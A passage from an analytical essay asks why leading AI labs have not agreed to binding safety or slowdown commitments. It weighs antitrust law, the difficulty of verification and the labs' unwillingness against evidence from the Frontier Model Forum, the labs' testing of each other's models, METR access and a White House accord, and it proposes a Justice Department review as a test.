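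| What to look at | If the law is the obstacle | If verification is the obstacle | If the labs don't want to slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises that rivals can easily check | Labs sign the clearly lawful ones and avoid limits on release | Labs sign both | Labs sign those that cost little |
| Low-risk information sharing | Labs share what is clearly lawful | Labs share | Labs share |
| Slowing down without an agreement | Several labs slow down at about the same time | Labs slow down briefly, because rivals might not | Labs slow down only when it suits them |
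| Making themselves easier to check | Labs prepare for the day they get a waiver | Labs spend heavily | Labs do little beyond what helps their reputation |
| After legal clearance | Labs sign within months | Talks stall over inspections | Labs find new objections |

Information sharing through the Frontier Model Forum is consistent with every explanation for the lack of safety agreements, because it is a small burden on a lab and slows nobody down. It also resembles the sharing of cyber threats that the antitrust agencies approved of in 2014. The forum shows that rival labs can cooperate, but a company determined to race would have joined it as readily as one that wanted a pause.

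The 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models is only slightly more revealing. The labs may have left out unreleased models for fear of regulators, as Felstead suggests, but they also had other reasons. Sharing an unreleased model would have shown a competitor how far ahead its developer was, and testing it might have delayed its launch.

Months later, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models. This shows that they were willing to let at least one outsider see unreleased work. It doesn't show whether antitrust law or commercial secrecy made the labs keep such models from each other, because using an independent evaluator reduces both problems. A better test would be whether OpenAI and Anthropic extended their exchange to unreleased models after the Justice Department said they could.

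The lack of a binding limit on releases is more informative, because rivals could check compliance using public evidence alone. If verification were the only obstacle, the labs should have agreed to a limit by now. Antitrust law could explain why they haven't, because jointly delaying releases restricts output, but so could unwillingness. A promise to run common tests and publish the results would be easy to check and much safer legally. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have moved some way towards that with their planned standards body, which Meta opposes. Meta's opposition fits Zuckerberg's stated view that the industry needs no coordination, so in its case, unwillingness explains a good deal even without antitrust risk.

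The law also lets any company slow down by itself. If the leading labs trusted each other and antitrust risk were the only obstacle, several might have slowed down together without a contract. Instead, Anthropic released a new model in September while OpenAI was holding back some of its work, and OpenAI's pauses were mostly short enough to fit any of the explanations.

Antitrust law can't explain why verification research is still a small field, so the field's size remains evidence against the idea that the labs badly want a pause. Anthropic's decision to give METR employee-level access is evidence for it. Together, these facts suggest that Anthropic takes verification seriously but has not yet treated it as urgent.

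### Two partial tests of legal clearance

Nobody has yet seen what the labs would do with a full antitrust exemption. The closest example is the White House accord, in which the government brought competitors together and encouraged them to regulate themselves. They agreed to meet regularly, set safety standards and put four layers of controls in place. Baker Botts lists the four layers: controls during training and deployment, internal teams to check them, outside auditors, and a board committee to review the audits and enforce repairs.

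The accord's signatories set no limit on their pace. Audit reports go to a committee of each company's own board, and none of the listed terms requires sharing them with rivals. These terms look like what companies would sign if they didn't want to slow down, but cautious lawyers might have produced the same ones because, as Legal 500 points out, the accord gave the companies no immunity from antitrust suits. The administration itself didn't want a slowdown. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) reports that the accord is 308 words long and quotes David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, as saying it was "no substitute for hard law".

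The arms control talks described earlier are the other partial test. They suggest that distrust can obstruct a deal even where antitrust law does not apply, though the governments also had other motives.

The labs could run a more direct test without waiting for Congress. They could ask the Justice Department to review one narrow plan, such as a 60-day hold on any model that fails an agreed hacking test, with an auditor reporting only whether each lab has complied. If the department approved the plan and the labs signed it, legal risk was probably much of what had held them back, though customers could still sue. If the labs refused to sign even with approval, verification could hardly be the reason, since rivals could easily check compliance with this plan. If they signed but then spent months arguing over who could inspect their training runs, verification would better explain why they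 hadn't agreed to limit development. If they never asked for a review, that would suggest they don't much want an agreement, although after *Buist* a careful lawyer might also tell them not to ask.
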